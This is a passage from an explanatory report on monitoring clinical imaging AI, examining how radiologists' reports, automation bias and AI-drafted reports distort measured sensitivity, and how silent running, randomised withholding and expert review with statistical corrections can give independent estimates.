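The results for embolism are fairly consistent. On scans done to look for clots, the AI found roughly 80% to 85% of the clots in the reports in three of the datasets, and 87% in the study by Mansuri and colleagues. Some of these teams overlap, since Mansuri also worked on the Emory study, but the agreement across different labellers makes it likely that the software misses a noticeable share of the clots that radiologists report. It seems to do worse on scans done for other reasons, where Mansuri and colleagues found a sensitivity of 73.5% and O'Herlihy and colleagues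 65.6%. Clots are harder to see on these scans because the contrast dye is often timed for a different part of the body.

For haemorrhage, the measured sensitivity ranges from 46% to 92%. The products and patients differ, but the two Emory results suggest that the choice of labeller and exclusions can affect measured sensitivity as much as the software does. A hospital should therefore be wary of comparing its haemorrhage results with a published figure unless both use the same definitions.

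Radiologists had access to the AI output in at least six of the nine studies, and probably in the others. The results therefore measure agreement between the AI and radiologists it may have influenced.

Aidoc has the clearest financial interest because it sells the software in its study. Rohren and colleagues include staff of Radiology Partners, whose practices supplied the scans. One of them, Walter Wiggins, is the group's director of clinical AI and described its use of LLMs for monitoring in Radiology Business' *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment*. The group therefore has a reason to want this kind of monitoring to look good. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues are university researchers, but the AI's developer supplied some of their data and helped with the research. The Emory and Dublin teams evaluated software their own hospitals used.

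These interests seem to have affected the presentation more than the data. Aidoc leads with a discrepancy rate of 3.1% and Emory with a sensitivity well below the clearance figure, but the share of reported clots that the AI found works out to about 80% in both sets of numbers.

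## How far does agreement with the report show that the AI is right?

When an AI output and a report agree, both may be right or both may be wrong. How strongly agreement suggests that the AI is right depends on how often radiologists make mistakes and whether they make them on the same scans as the AI. The AI tends to look worse than it is if their mistakes are unrelated to its own, and better than it is if they make the same mistakes.

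### How often radiologists are wrong

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) gives an error rate of 3–5% in everyday reporting and about 30% in retrospective studies. The rates probably differ partly because many retrospective studies start with patients who turned out to be ill. In one such study, radiologists had missed 19% of lung cancers on chest X-rays.

Radiologists can have a low overall error rate but poor sensitivity for a disease. If 5% of patients have the disease and radiologists miss a fifth of those cases, the missed cases make up only 1% of all scans.

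Disagreement also varies with the type of scan and the person rereading it. Brady lists major disagreements on 5–9% of emergency X-rays, and on 13% of brain and spine scans when neuroradiologists reread scans first read by general radiologists. At Massachusetts General Hospital, three experienced radiologists reread 60 CTs of the abdomen and pelvis. They had major disagreements with other people's reports in 26% of cases and with their own earlier reports in 32%.

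Other reviews give lower figures. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) found discrepancy rates between 0.4% and 22% across 46 studies. Many discrepancies are also minor. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants disagreed with trainees' provisional reports on 14.5% of 993 urgent scans, but the discrepancy would have changed the patient's care in only 5.6% of all the scans. Final reports should contain fewer errors than these provisional ones.

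A hospital can't apply a single error rate from this literature to its haemorrhage reports. It would need its own radiologists' sensitivity and specificity for haemorrhage.

### What unrelated errors do to the AI's score

Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives a formula for a test's apparent sensitivity when the reference is imperfect. Here, *p* is the share of patients with the disease, and Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity. R marks the report's values and A the AI's.

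The reports that describe the disease come from two groups of patients. Some patients really have it, and their share of all patients is *p* × SeR. The others are false positives, with a share of (1 − *p*) × (1 − SpR). The AI flags a fraction SeA of the real cases and a fraction (1 − SpA) of the false ones. Dividing the flagged cases by all the reported cases gives:

> Apparent sensitivity = [*p* × SeR × SeA + (1 − *p*) × (1 − SpR) × (1 − SpA)] / [*p* × SeR + (1 − *p*) × (1 − SpR)]

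Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have a disease. The AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the reports have a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. The reports identify 475 of the 500 real cases and wrongly describe the disease in 95 of the other 9,500 patients, which makes 570 positive reports. The AI flags about 427 of the 475 real cases and 5 of the 95 false ones. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 432 / 570, or 76%.

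The 95 false positives cause the whole shortfall. If the radiologists had missed 25 cases but reported no false positives, the AI's apparent sensitivity would have been the correct 90%. As with labelling errors, the problem grows as the disease becomes rarer. With the same AI and radiologists, apparent sensitivity would be 83% at a prevalence of 10% and 61% at 2%.

Sherwin also solves the equations in the other direction, to recover the true sensitivity from the apparent one. This looks like a way out, but the answer depends heavily on the accuracy that the hospital assumes for its reports. In the example with 10,000 patients, small changes to the assumed specificity give very different results:

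| Assumed specificity of the reports | Corrected sensitivity of the AI |
|---|---|
| 98.5% | 99.6% |
| 99% (the true value) | 90% |
| 99.5% | 82% |

Few hospitals know the specificity of their reports to within half a percentage point. One of Sherwin's examples shows how fragile the correction is. For 110 patients and a reference with 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity, Sherwin gives the test's corrected specificity as 100%, but the formula returns 101.5%, which is impossible. Such a result means the accuracy assumed for the reference doesn't fit the data, or the sample is too small.

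### When the report and the AI share mistakes

The formula works only if the AI and the radiologist make unrelated mistakes. Sherwin considers this assumption reasonable when two tests work by different mechanisms, but an AI and a radiologist work from the same image. A faint clot is hard for both to detect, even if each reads the image without the other's result.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* uses a hypothetical example to show how overlapping errors can inflate a test's apparent sensitivity. The example compares a test that finds 80% of cases with a reference that finds 50% of cases and raises no false alarms. If their errors are unrelated, the test's apparent sensitivity is the correct 80%. If the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among patients with the disease, the apparent sensitivity rises to 96%.

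In radiology, the AI can also change the report directly. Suppose the AI finds 90 of 100 diseased patients. A radiologist who sees its output confirms all 90 and finds five of the ten that the AI missed. The reports describe 95 cases, so the AI's apparent sensitivity is 90 / 95, or 94.7%. The other five patients are missing from the calculation because neither the AI nor the radiologist found their disease.

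The radiologist in this example did nothing wrong with the alerts and may have checked each one carefully. The AI looks more accurate than it is because it helped with the cases it found but not with the ones it missed. Software that improves the reports can therefore make them a worse measure of its own accuracy.

Accepting false alarms adds to the problem. In the example with 10,000 patients, suppose the radiologists again reach a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. This time they report all 450 cases that the AI finds and half of the 50 it misses, and their 95 false positives are all false alarms that they accepted from the AI. The results differ greatly from those with unrelated errors:

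| AI's performance | True value | Apparent value if errors are unrelated | Apparent value if reports follow the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity** | 90% | 76% | 96% |
| **Specificity** | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 49% | 47% | 59% |

The reports are equally accurate in both cases, so even a hospital that knew its radiologists' exact error rate could not tell which column applied unless it also knew which scans they got wrong.

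This is incorporation bias, in which the result of the test under study has influenced the reference standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* uses the term more narrowly, for a test that forms part of the reference. It also describes diagnostic review bias, in which people search the reference images harder because they know the test was positive. A sentence copied from an AI draft is an example of incorporation bias in the narrower sense, and an AI alert that makes a radiologist look again is an example of diagnostic review bias. Both biases usually make the AI look more accurate than it is.

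### How easily radiologists follow a wrong result

Automation bias makes the problem worse because it leads radiologists to repeat the AI's errors in their reports. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

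In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Correct suggestions probably raised the 80% and 82% figures, so these differences overstate how much wrong suggestions reduce accuracy compared with having no AI. The AI's suggestions were also wrong very often in this experiment.

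*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial product and found a smaller effect. Nine radiologists in Munich each read 20 brain scans with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI raised a false alarm on half of the scans. The three least experienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm at the site of the false alarm in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 either way.

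Some of the less experienced readers may only have moved from "certainly absent" to "likely absent". This matters for monitoring because a radiologist who doubts an alert may report the finding as possible instead of rejecting it. If the labeller counts possible findings as present, the hospital will record a false alarm as correct.

Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) also found that experience mattered. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, they gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Early trainees chose the right management in 77% of cases when the estimate was sound and 45% when it was wrong. Advanced trainees chose correctly in about 90% of cases either way. However, the trainees had no images to check, so the estimate may have influenced them more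 than it would in a reading room.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* recorded people's decisions on X-rays before and after they saw AI feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). This study probably measures the size of the effect better than the mammogram experiment, because it compares each person's decisions with their own earlier ones.

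Radiologists may not think AI sways them easily. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 2 of 65 said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. They may be right that this product didn't sway them easily, since fewer than one in five thought its false alarms were acceptably infrequent. Radiologists may find it harder to overrule a product with a better record.

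Routine data can't easily show whether radiologists defer to the AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists accepted negative AI results 13 percentage points more often than positive ones. Deference could explain this gap, but most scans show no embolism, so radiologists who never looked at the AI output would also agree with most of its negative results.

### Reports that begin as AI drafts

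When a radiologist writes a report from scratch, the AI's output affects the text only if it changes the radiologist's mind. When the report starts as an AI draft, the AI's findings stay in unless the radiologist removes them, and any it omitted stay out unless the radiologist adds them.

Omissions are the harder problem because there is nothing on the page to correct. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers noted missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of AI drafts and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports. The rates were similar, but omissions were common enough that radiologists can't rely on a draft being complete.

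The software appears better when radiologists check its drafts less carefully. If the drafts include 80 of 100 real findings and a careful radiologist adds ten of the missing 20, the drafts have a sensitivity of 89% (80 / 90) measured against the final reports. If a hurried radiologist adds only three, the same drafts appear 96% sensitive (80 / 83).

Drafts save time partly because radiologists can reuse the text. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists could copy and edit AI-written CT reports, and the average time they reported for reading and writing fell from 26 minutes to 13. They said they had missed nothing in their own review of the images. That is reassuring, but as in Huang and colleagues' study of AI drafts, unedited text does not prove that the radiologist checked it.

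An experiment with brain MRI shows that AI text can improve reports while also adding its own errors to them. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists changed their diagnosis in 128 of 500 cases after seeing an LLM's suggestion, 104 times correctly and 24 times wrongly. In another ten cases, they made the same kind of error with and without the LLM. So 24 of the 34 wrong final diagnoses came from changes made with the LLM's help. A hospital that used the final diagnoses to judge the LLM would be least likely to find these 24 errors.

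Fluent, confident text may also be more persuasive than a mark on an image. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### Who is right when they disagree?

Disagreements are more informative than agreements because at least one side must be wrong. Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, counted how often each side was right in a study in Singapore. Seventeen radiologists read mammograms from 500 women, first without AI and later with it. Half of the women had biopsy-confirmed cancer, and the others had a benign biopsy or no breast cancer diagnosis over two years.

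| | Consultants | Senior trainees | Junior trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right, reader missed a cancer** | 157 | 215 | 502 |
| **AI right, reader raised a false alarm** | 17 | 23 | 58 |
| **Reader right, AI missed a cancer** | 66 | 60 | 97 |
| **Reader right, AI raised a false alarm** | 79 | 82 | 181 |
| **Total disagreements** | 319 | 380 | 838 |
| **Share in which the AI was right** | 55% | 63% | 67% |

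The counts fit the readers' results only in the session with AI, so the readers had seen the AI's output and overruled it. When overruling it, even the consultants were wrong more than half the time. A hospital that treated their reports as the truth would have counted 174 correct AI outputs as errors.

But these shares depend on the mix of cases. In a screening programme, perhaps six women in 1,000 have cancer, compared with 500 in 1,000 here. If the AI and the consultants each made errors at the same rates as they did here, screening 10,000 women would produce about 968 disagreements. The AI would be right in 178 of them, or 18%, because most disagreements would come from false alarms, and the AI raised more of those than the consultants did.

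The mix also changes the AI's apparent sensitivity when the consultants' readings serve as the reference. Its true sensitivity, calculated from the published counts, was about 80%, but it flagged 89% of the mammograms that the consultants called cancer. If the AI's errors had been unrelated to the consultants', it would have flagged only 77%, so the two tended to find and miss the same cancers. Some of this overlap may come from the AI's influence on the consultants, and some from cancers that are hard for anyone to see. About two thirds of the women had dense breasts, which can hide tumours.

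If cancer were as rare as it is in screening, the apparent sensitivity would drop to about 49%, because most of the consultants' positive readings would be false alarms and the AI would flag fewer than half of those. Software with a true sensitivity of 80% could therefore appear 89% or 49% sensitive, depending on how common cancer is. This calculation also assumes that readers behave the same way when cancer is rare, which may not be true.

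Results differ for other products and patients. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested AI on children with brittle bone disease. When most of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI, the majority was right in 76 of 86 cases. However, a majority of seven is more reliable than one reader, and the disease makes the bones look unusual.

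The radiologists in that study also agreed with one another more when they used the AI. Their agreement score for whole examinations rose from 0.52 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. A second radiologist who has seen the same AI output is therefore a less independent check than one who has not.

A later diagnosis can also contradict the report. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* describes some patients in the LungIMPACT trial who were later diagnosed with cancer after a reader had dismissed a positive AI finding. The reviewers knew of only a few cases in which the reader had made a definite error, so even a reasonable report can be the wrong reference for judging the AI.

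### How to get an independent reading

Benjamin and colleagues' definition of feedback includes input from an expert who has or has not seen the AI output. Their design for approved products automatically shows the output with each relevant scan, so the reports would not be independent of it, however many the system collected.

One remedy is to record the radiologist's first impression before showing the AI output. The radiologist reads the scan and enters "haemorrhage" or "no haemorrhage", and the system saves the answer with the time before revealing the AI's result. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* used this approach with trainees reading mammograms. When asked why they had changed their minds, some trainees said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said that they trusted it more than themselves.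 A final report would not distinguish between these reasons.

Asking radiologists to record their reading before they see the AI's result adds a step to every scan, although a hospital could ask for it only on a random sample. It also doesn't suit software that moves urgent scans to the top of the list, because a scan's position reveals the result. Radiologists who know that the AI will follow may also take less care over the first reading.

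Silent running, in which the software analyses every scan but nobody reading the scans sees the output, avoids both problems. Google's mammography software ran this way at the two London services. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a platform that returns a model to silent mode for retesting if monitoring finds a problem, and goes back to an earlier state if the problem remains.

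To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 140 patients with the disease. At a prevalence of 5%, that means 2,800 scans, or eight weeks at 50 scans a day. Patients get no benefit from the software while it runs silently, with its results hidden from radiologists. This is easy to justify before the hospital starts using a product or a new version, but much harder once doctors rely on it. Silent running also can't measure how the software and the radiologists perform together.

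A hospital that wants continuous independent data could hide the AI output from radiologists for a random share of scans. The software would still analyse these scans, and the hospital would compare the hidden results with the radiologists' reports. If the AI appeared 95% sensitive on scans where radiologists saw its output and 88% sensitive on the others, the gap would suggest that the AI was influencing the reports.

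If the hospital withheld the output from 10% of scans, it would need about 80 weeks to collect the same 140 patients. If radiologists missed 10% of cases without the AI and 5% with it, they would miss seven more of those patients than if they had seen the output. The hospital could reduce this harm by revealing the output as soon as the radiologist signed the report, and keeping the first version of the report for the comparison. It would also have to mark the scans as "AI result withheld" so that radiologists didn't mistake the missing alert for a negative result.

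Randomisation doesn't always make monitoring faster. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated software that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital. Doctors arrange more follow-up for patients with a high predicted risk, which changes the outcome being predicted. Monitoring that ignored this effect was sometimes the fastest method and sometimes among the slowest. Without randomisation, the simulated doctors chose follow-up less than half the time. Randomising the choice sped up detection of changes in patients' risk with follow-up, but slowed detection of changes in their risk without it.

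The simulation randomised treatment, whereas a hospital monitoring imaging AI would randomise whether radiologists see the AI output, so the result may not apply directly. Still, it suggests that randomising helps most when it provides data that are rare in routine practice, such as reports written without the AI output.

Comparing radiologists who have access to the AI with colleagues who don't takes less work, but the groups may differ in skill or see different patients. Having the same people read the same scans with and without the AI avoids this problem but takes many hours. The 17,000 readings in the Singapore study took about 294 hours, based on its average reading times. The study's readers also always used the AI in the second session, so practice could explain some of their improvement.

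Even a careful comparison needs a reference that the AI has not influenced. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) compare how often people appear to rely on AI when the reference is the dataset's original label or an independent consensus. They plan to release both labels for each image, which would let others check how much the choice of reference changes the result.

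### Can a biased measure still reveal a change?

A hospital may not need to know the AI's true sensitivity if it only wants to know whether performance has fallen. If comparison with the reports always overestimates sensitivity by the same amount, the estimates will still show a fall correctly.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, describe when this argument holds. They studied software that predicts what a patient's risk would be without extra treatment, and they used data only from patients who received none. Those patients may differ from the rest, which biases the measured risk. But if the bias at each level of predicted risk stays the same over time, subtracting an earlier measurement from a later one removes the bias.

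In imaging, the bias would rarely be a fixed number of points. If reports contain no false positives and radiologists confirm everything real that the AI finds, the AI's apparent sensitivity depends on its true sensitivity and on the share of its missed cases that radiologists catch:

| Share of the AI's missed cases that radiologists catch | Apparent sensitivity when the AI finds 90% | Apparent sensitivity when the AI finds 80% |
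|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 80% |
| Half | 94.7% | 88.9% |
| One in five | 97.8% | 95.2% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

If radiologists always catch half of the cases the AI misses, a real fall of ten points in the AI's sensitivity appears as a fall of about six when measured against their reports. The hospital can still detect the fall, but needs more scans to be sure. If radiologists catch none of the missed cases, the hospital can't detect the fall from the reports.

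The worst case is when the radiologists change at the same time as the AI. Suppose the AI's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, while the radiologists come to trust it more and catch only a fifth of the cases it misses, down from half. The AI's apparent sensitivity, measured against their reports, then rises slightly from 94.7% to 95.2%.

Feng and colleagues saw a similar problem in their simulations, where detection took longest when the bias and the software's performance changed together. They also simulated doctors trusting the software too much. This made little difference when the change affected low-risk and high-risk patients alike, but it delayed detection substantially when the change was concentrated in high-risk patients, because doctors treated nearly all of them and few remained in the data.

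Radiologists' responses to AI do change in practice, as the falling rejection rate in the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues shows. While those responses are changing, a steady rate of agreement between the AI and the reports would be weak evidence that the AI's performance was steady.

The argument works only if the radiologists' accuracy, their use of the AI, the labeller and the mix of patients all stay about the same. Even when the errors are unrelated, a drop in prevalence from 5% to 2% would lower the apparent sensitivity in the earlier example from 76% to 61%. A hospital can track the mix of patients from its own records. To check the radiologists' reliance on the AI, it could withhold the output for a small random sample of scans every few months and see whether the gap between reports written with and without it has changed.

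## What does retrospective expert review add, and what does it cost?

In retrospective expert review, the hospital can hide the AI output and the original report from the specialists who reread the scans. Their labels are then independent of both, unlike reports written with the AI output on screen. The specialists can also find disease that both the AI and the radiologist missed, which comparing the AI output with the report could not reveal.

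### How to run a review

The hospital first chooses which scans to review. A simple random sample is the safest choice because its results apply to every scan the AI processed, but reviewers spend most of their time reading scans of healthy patients. The hospital can instead sample some groups, such as flagged scans, more heavily, as long as it records each scan's chance of selection. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) compared such designs on six datasets. With 100 labels on images of handwritten digits, the best design was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. Scans are harder to read than digits, so a hospital shouldn't count on a gain of that size.

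*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests labelling the cases on which the AI is least certain, since it often performs worst there. This works well for finding errors, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are, because reviewers never check the cases on which the AI is confident.

*Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues, 2025) describes a review at Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust. Aidoc's software had searched 5,042 chest CTs for incidental pulmonary embolism. Two consultant radiologists independently reread all 93 flagged scans and a random 107 of the others, without knowing which ones the software had flagged, and a third settled their disagreements. The team had no funding for the review, so it chose 200 scans as a compromise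 between useful statistics and the radiologists' work-life balance.

Blinding can fail in less obvious ways than showing experts the AI's answer. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, three senior radiologists discussed every scan on which they disagreed with one another or with the AI. The AI's output therefore affected which scans got a second look, and a clot missed by both the radiologists and the AI would not have been discussed. In *Rapid vessel segmentation and reconstruction of head and neck angiograms*, staff corrected artery outlines that the team's own model had drawn. This saves time, but the final outlines may keep some of the model's mistakes.

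Experts should still see earlier scans and the reason for the examination. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024), a reviewer without access to earlier scans picked out 47 X-rays with apparently important findings missing from the report. The hospitals' own radiologists rejected 12 of them, three because the finding was old and unchanged. But experts should not know how common the disease is in the sample. In the London review, nearly half the scans had an AI alert, and a reader who knew this might look harder for clots. The three specialists in *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* labelled 420 X-rays without knowing how common disease was in the sample, though they also had no patient details.

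One expert reviewer is rarely enough. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists reread 120 X-rays from each of two public datasets, and each agreed with the report-derived labels less than 60% of the time. When they disagreed with each other, usually one saw the labelled disease and the other saw nothing or couldn't tell. A third reader could have broken those ties. If three readers each miss 10% of cases and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote misses only 2.8%. In practice the gain is smaller, because readers tend to miss the same faint findings.

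Before the review starts, the hospital should decide how to settle disagreements between reviewers. It could use a majority vote, as in *CheXpert* (2019), which treated the vote of five radiologists as the ground truth for its test X-rays, or a third reader, as in London. It also needs a label for scans that remain unclear. The embolism study with the consensus discussions excluded such scans, which probably made the AI look better.

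### How many scans?

The number of diseased patients needed to measure sensitivity depends on the expected sensitivity, Se, and the acceptable margin of error, *d*:

> Diseased patients needed = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / *d*²

For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or about 138 patients. As with silent running, finding that many requires about 2,770 random scans at 5% prevalence. At 1.6%, the share of scans in which the London team confirmed a clot, the hospital needs about 8,600.

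Accepting a margin of ten points cuts the number of scans needed to a quarter, or about 690 at 5% prevalence. Specificity is much easier to measure because most patients are healthy. The same 2,770 scans would be enough to estimate a specificity of 95% to within one point.

### Reading time and money

*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that medical imaging studies rarely report labelling time. Published figures range from seconds to more than 20 minutes per examination. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* gives times for several kinds of breast imaging, including tomosynthesis, a mammogram made of thin slices. *On the construction of a large-scale database* reports how long doctors took to outline defects on lung scintigraphy, which uses a radioactive tracer to show air and blood flow.

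| Task | Time per examination | Hours for 2,770 examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a disagreement between AI and report on a chest X-ray | 3 seconds | 2 |
| Reading a mammogram | 35–76 seconds | 27–58 |
| Reading a shortened breast MRI | 56–78 seconds | 43–60 |
| Reading breast tomosynthesis | 2.8 minutes | 130 |
| Outlining defects on lung scintigraphy | 3.5 minutes | 162 |
| Outlining the arteries on a head and neck CT | 22 minutes | 1,016 |

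The three-second figure comes from Topff and colleagues, whose reviewer checked 5,289 disagreements in less than five hours because most of the AI's findings were obviously false. The reviewer also had the report and a heatmap of the AI's finding on screen, so this was a quick check of the AI rather than a fresh reading.

A second reader roughly doubles the hours, except for the arteries, where several people had already worked on each scan. Two readers who each spent 3.5 minutes on 2,770 scans would need about 323 hours. In *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?*, radiologists took an average of 32.8 hours to label the text of 2,923 CT reports, at a labour cost of about €1,230, or €37 an hour. At that rate, the two-reader review would cost roughly €12,000, and senior specialists may well be more expensive. LLMs labelled the same 2,923 reports for an average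 of €2.60.

### Expert review compared with routine reports

| | Routine reports | Retrospective expert review |
|---|---|---|
| **Label quality** | One radiologist's reading, plus any labelling errors | Several specialists' readings, usually better but still fallible |
| **Independence from the AI** | Weak if the radiologist saw the AI output | Strong if the experts see neither the AI output nor the report |
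| **Location of findings** | Usually described in words, sometimes incomplete | Experts can mark every lesion, but this is slow |
| **Coverage** | Nearly every scan | Usually hundreds or a few thousand scans |
| **Delay** | Hours or days | Often months, or about a week with small regular batches |
| **Cost** | Very low per scan once the system works | Often minutes of each reader's time per scan |
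| **Continuous use** | Yes | Only with small regular samples |

Benjamin and colleagues argue against relying on expert review mainly because of the effort it takes. They doubt that experts can keep it up, and they point to the work of assembling scans from many hospitals and to an earlier labelling project in which precise marking proved too slow and hard to reproduce. They argue that rough locations from everyday reports are often good enough. Yet they also call dedicated expert review the gold standard, and say only that their hyperlinked reports approach it.

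Expert review is costly, but a hospital could use it for continuous monitoring. Each week, experts could read 30 random scans from the previous week. The objection that expert review can't monitor software continuously applies to big one-off projects.

The case for expert review is strongest where reports omit findings. *A quantitative analysis of the improvement provided by comprehensive annotation* tested a program that finds lesions on CT. The program's measured sensitivity was 84% when only some of the lesions on the test scans were marked, and 56% after the same scans were marked more fully. The program was more likely to miss the lesions that had originally been left unmarked. If radiologists describe only representative lesions, their reports could also make a program's sensitivity look higher than it is.

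Expert review can also show that the reports are good enough for evaluating AI. *AI-Based CXR First Reading* used reports by single radiologists to evaluate AI on 4,752 chest X-rays, then had experts review a random sample. The experts agreed well with the reports, with a kappa of 0.79 (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). This supports using those reports to measure the AI's overall accuracy, though high agreement doesn't rule out a few missed cases of a rare disease.

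### Why reviewing only the disagreements misleads

With limited expert time, it is tempting to review only the scans on which the AI and the report disagree. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans:

| AI output | Report | Scans | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 430 | 430 |
| Positive | Negative | 480 | 40 |
| Negative | Positive | 60 | 50 |
| Negative | Negative | 9,030 | Unknown |

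Experts review the 540 disagreements and find 90 patients with the disease. If everyone in the first row has it too, the hospital then knows of 520 patients with the disease. The AI flagged 470 of them, a sensitivity of 90%.

This calculation assumes that no one in the last row has the disease. Suppose experts check a random 300 of the 9,030 scans in that row and find two patients with the disease. At that rate, about 60 patients in the row have it, and the AI's sensitivity falls to 470 / 580, or 81%.

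The new estimate is very uncertain because it depends on two cases. The exact 95% confidence interval for two in 300 is 0.08% to 2.4%. In the last row, that means between 7 and 216 missed patients and a sensitivity between 64% and 89%. Even 89% is below the sensitivity calculated from the disagreements alone.

Reviewing the disagreements still works well for false alarms. It corrects the positive predictive value from 47% (430 / 910) to 52% (470 / 910). The 60 missed patients don't affect that figure, and they change the specificity by less than 0.1 percentage points.

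In the London review, Ambrogio and colleagues sampled the scans the AI hadn't flagged, but counted all 4,842 unreviewed ones as free of clots. This gave a sensitivity of 96.4% for the full set of scans (81 of 84 clots). The experts had found three clots in the 106 unflagged scans they could assess. At that rate, all 4,948 unflagged scans would contain about 140 clots, and the sensitivity would be 37% (confidence interval about 17% to 74%).

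The true sensitivity is probably higher than 37%. That estimate implies clots in 4.4% of the scans, compared with 1.0% to 4.0% in earlier studies the paper cites. If the rate were 2.6%, the average in a meta-analysis of 12 studies, the sensitivity would be 62%. At least two of the three missed cases also had unusual features that could hide or mimic a clot. The review still doesn't support a sensitivity of 96%. Its positive predictive value of 87% is sound, because experts read every flagged scan.

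Reviewing more disagreements between the AI and the reader does not solve the problem of cancers that both miss. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports that experts completed 26,505 reviews in the LungIMPACT trial. These covered 94% of the disagreements, but only 28% of the trial's X-rays. A cancer that both missed would normally be among the 72% that the experts did not review.

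### Combining many reports with a few expert readings

The simplest correction is to weight each reviewed scan by the number of scans it represents. In the example, experts read 300 of the 9,030 scans in the last row, so each one represents about 30. The two missed patients therefore count as about 60. Scans from a row that experts reviewed in full get a weight of one.

Diagnostic researchers use the same idea to correct verification bias, which arises when a test's result affects who gets the definitive check. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, where 500 people are screened for cancer with an imaging test. Of the 100 with an abnormal result, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal result, only 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer.

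Among the people with biopsies, the test's sensitivity is 50 / 55, or 91%. The Begg and Greenes correction takes the cancer rate among biopsied people in each result group and applies it to the whole group. That gives about 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal results and 50 among the 400 normal ones, so the corrected sensitivity is 67 / 117, or 57%.

Cronin and Vickers also show that a few cases can change the corrected sensitivity a lot. If two, instead of five, of the 40 people with normal results had cancer, it would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none, 100%. A hospital whose experts find no missed cases in a small sample should therefore report the upper limit on how many there could be, not perfect sensitivity.

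The correction also assumes that, within each group, the choice of which patients to check does not depend on who is ill. Random selection guarantees this. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* instead reviewed 11 disagreements, chosen partly because the patients had also had a chest CT. Those patients may have been more badly injured than the rest, so weighting the 11 cases could not produce a reliable error rate, and the paper presented them only as illustrations.

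Prediction-powered inference makes fuller use of the reports. It starts with the cheap labels on all the scans, then uses a random expert sample to measure how wrong those labels are on average and subtracts the error. With labels of 1 for disease and 0 for no disease, the formula in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) becomes:

> Estimate = λ × (average report label on unreviewed scans) + average of (expert label − λ × report label) on reviewed scans

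λ sets how much weight the reports get. When λ is zero, the formula uses only the expert labels. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the reports are biased. A well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the expert labels alone.

Suppose experts read a random 1,000 of the 10,000 scans and find disease in 58, while the reports on the same scans describe it in 49. On the other 9,000 scans, the reports describe disease in 4.9%. With λ set to 1, the estimated prevalence is 4.9% plus the difference of 9 in 1,000 between the experts and the reports, or 5.8%. Its margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the experts' labels alone. Without the reports, experts would have to read about three and a half times as many scans to reach that precision.

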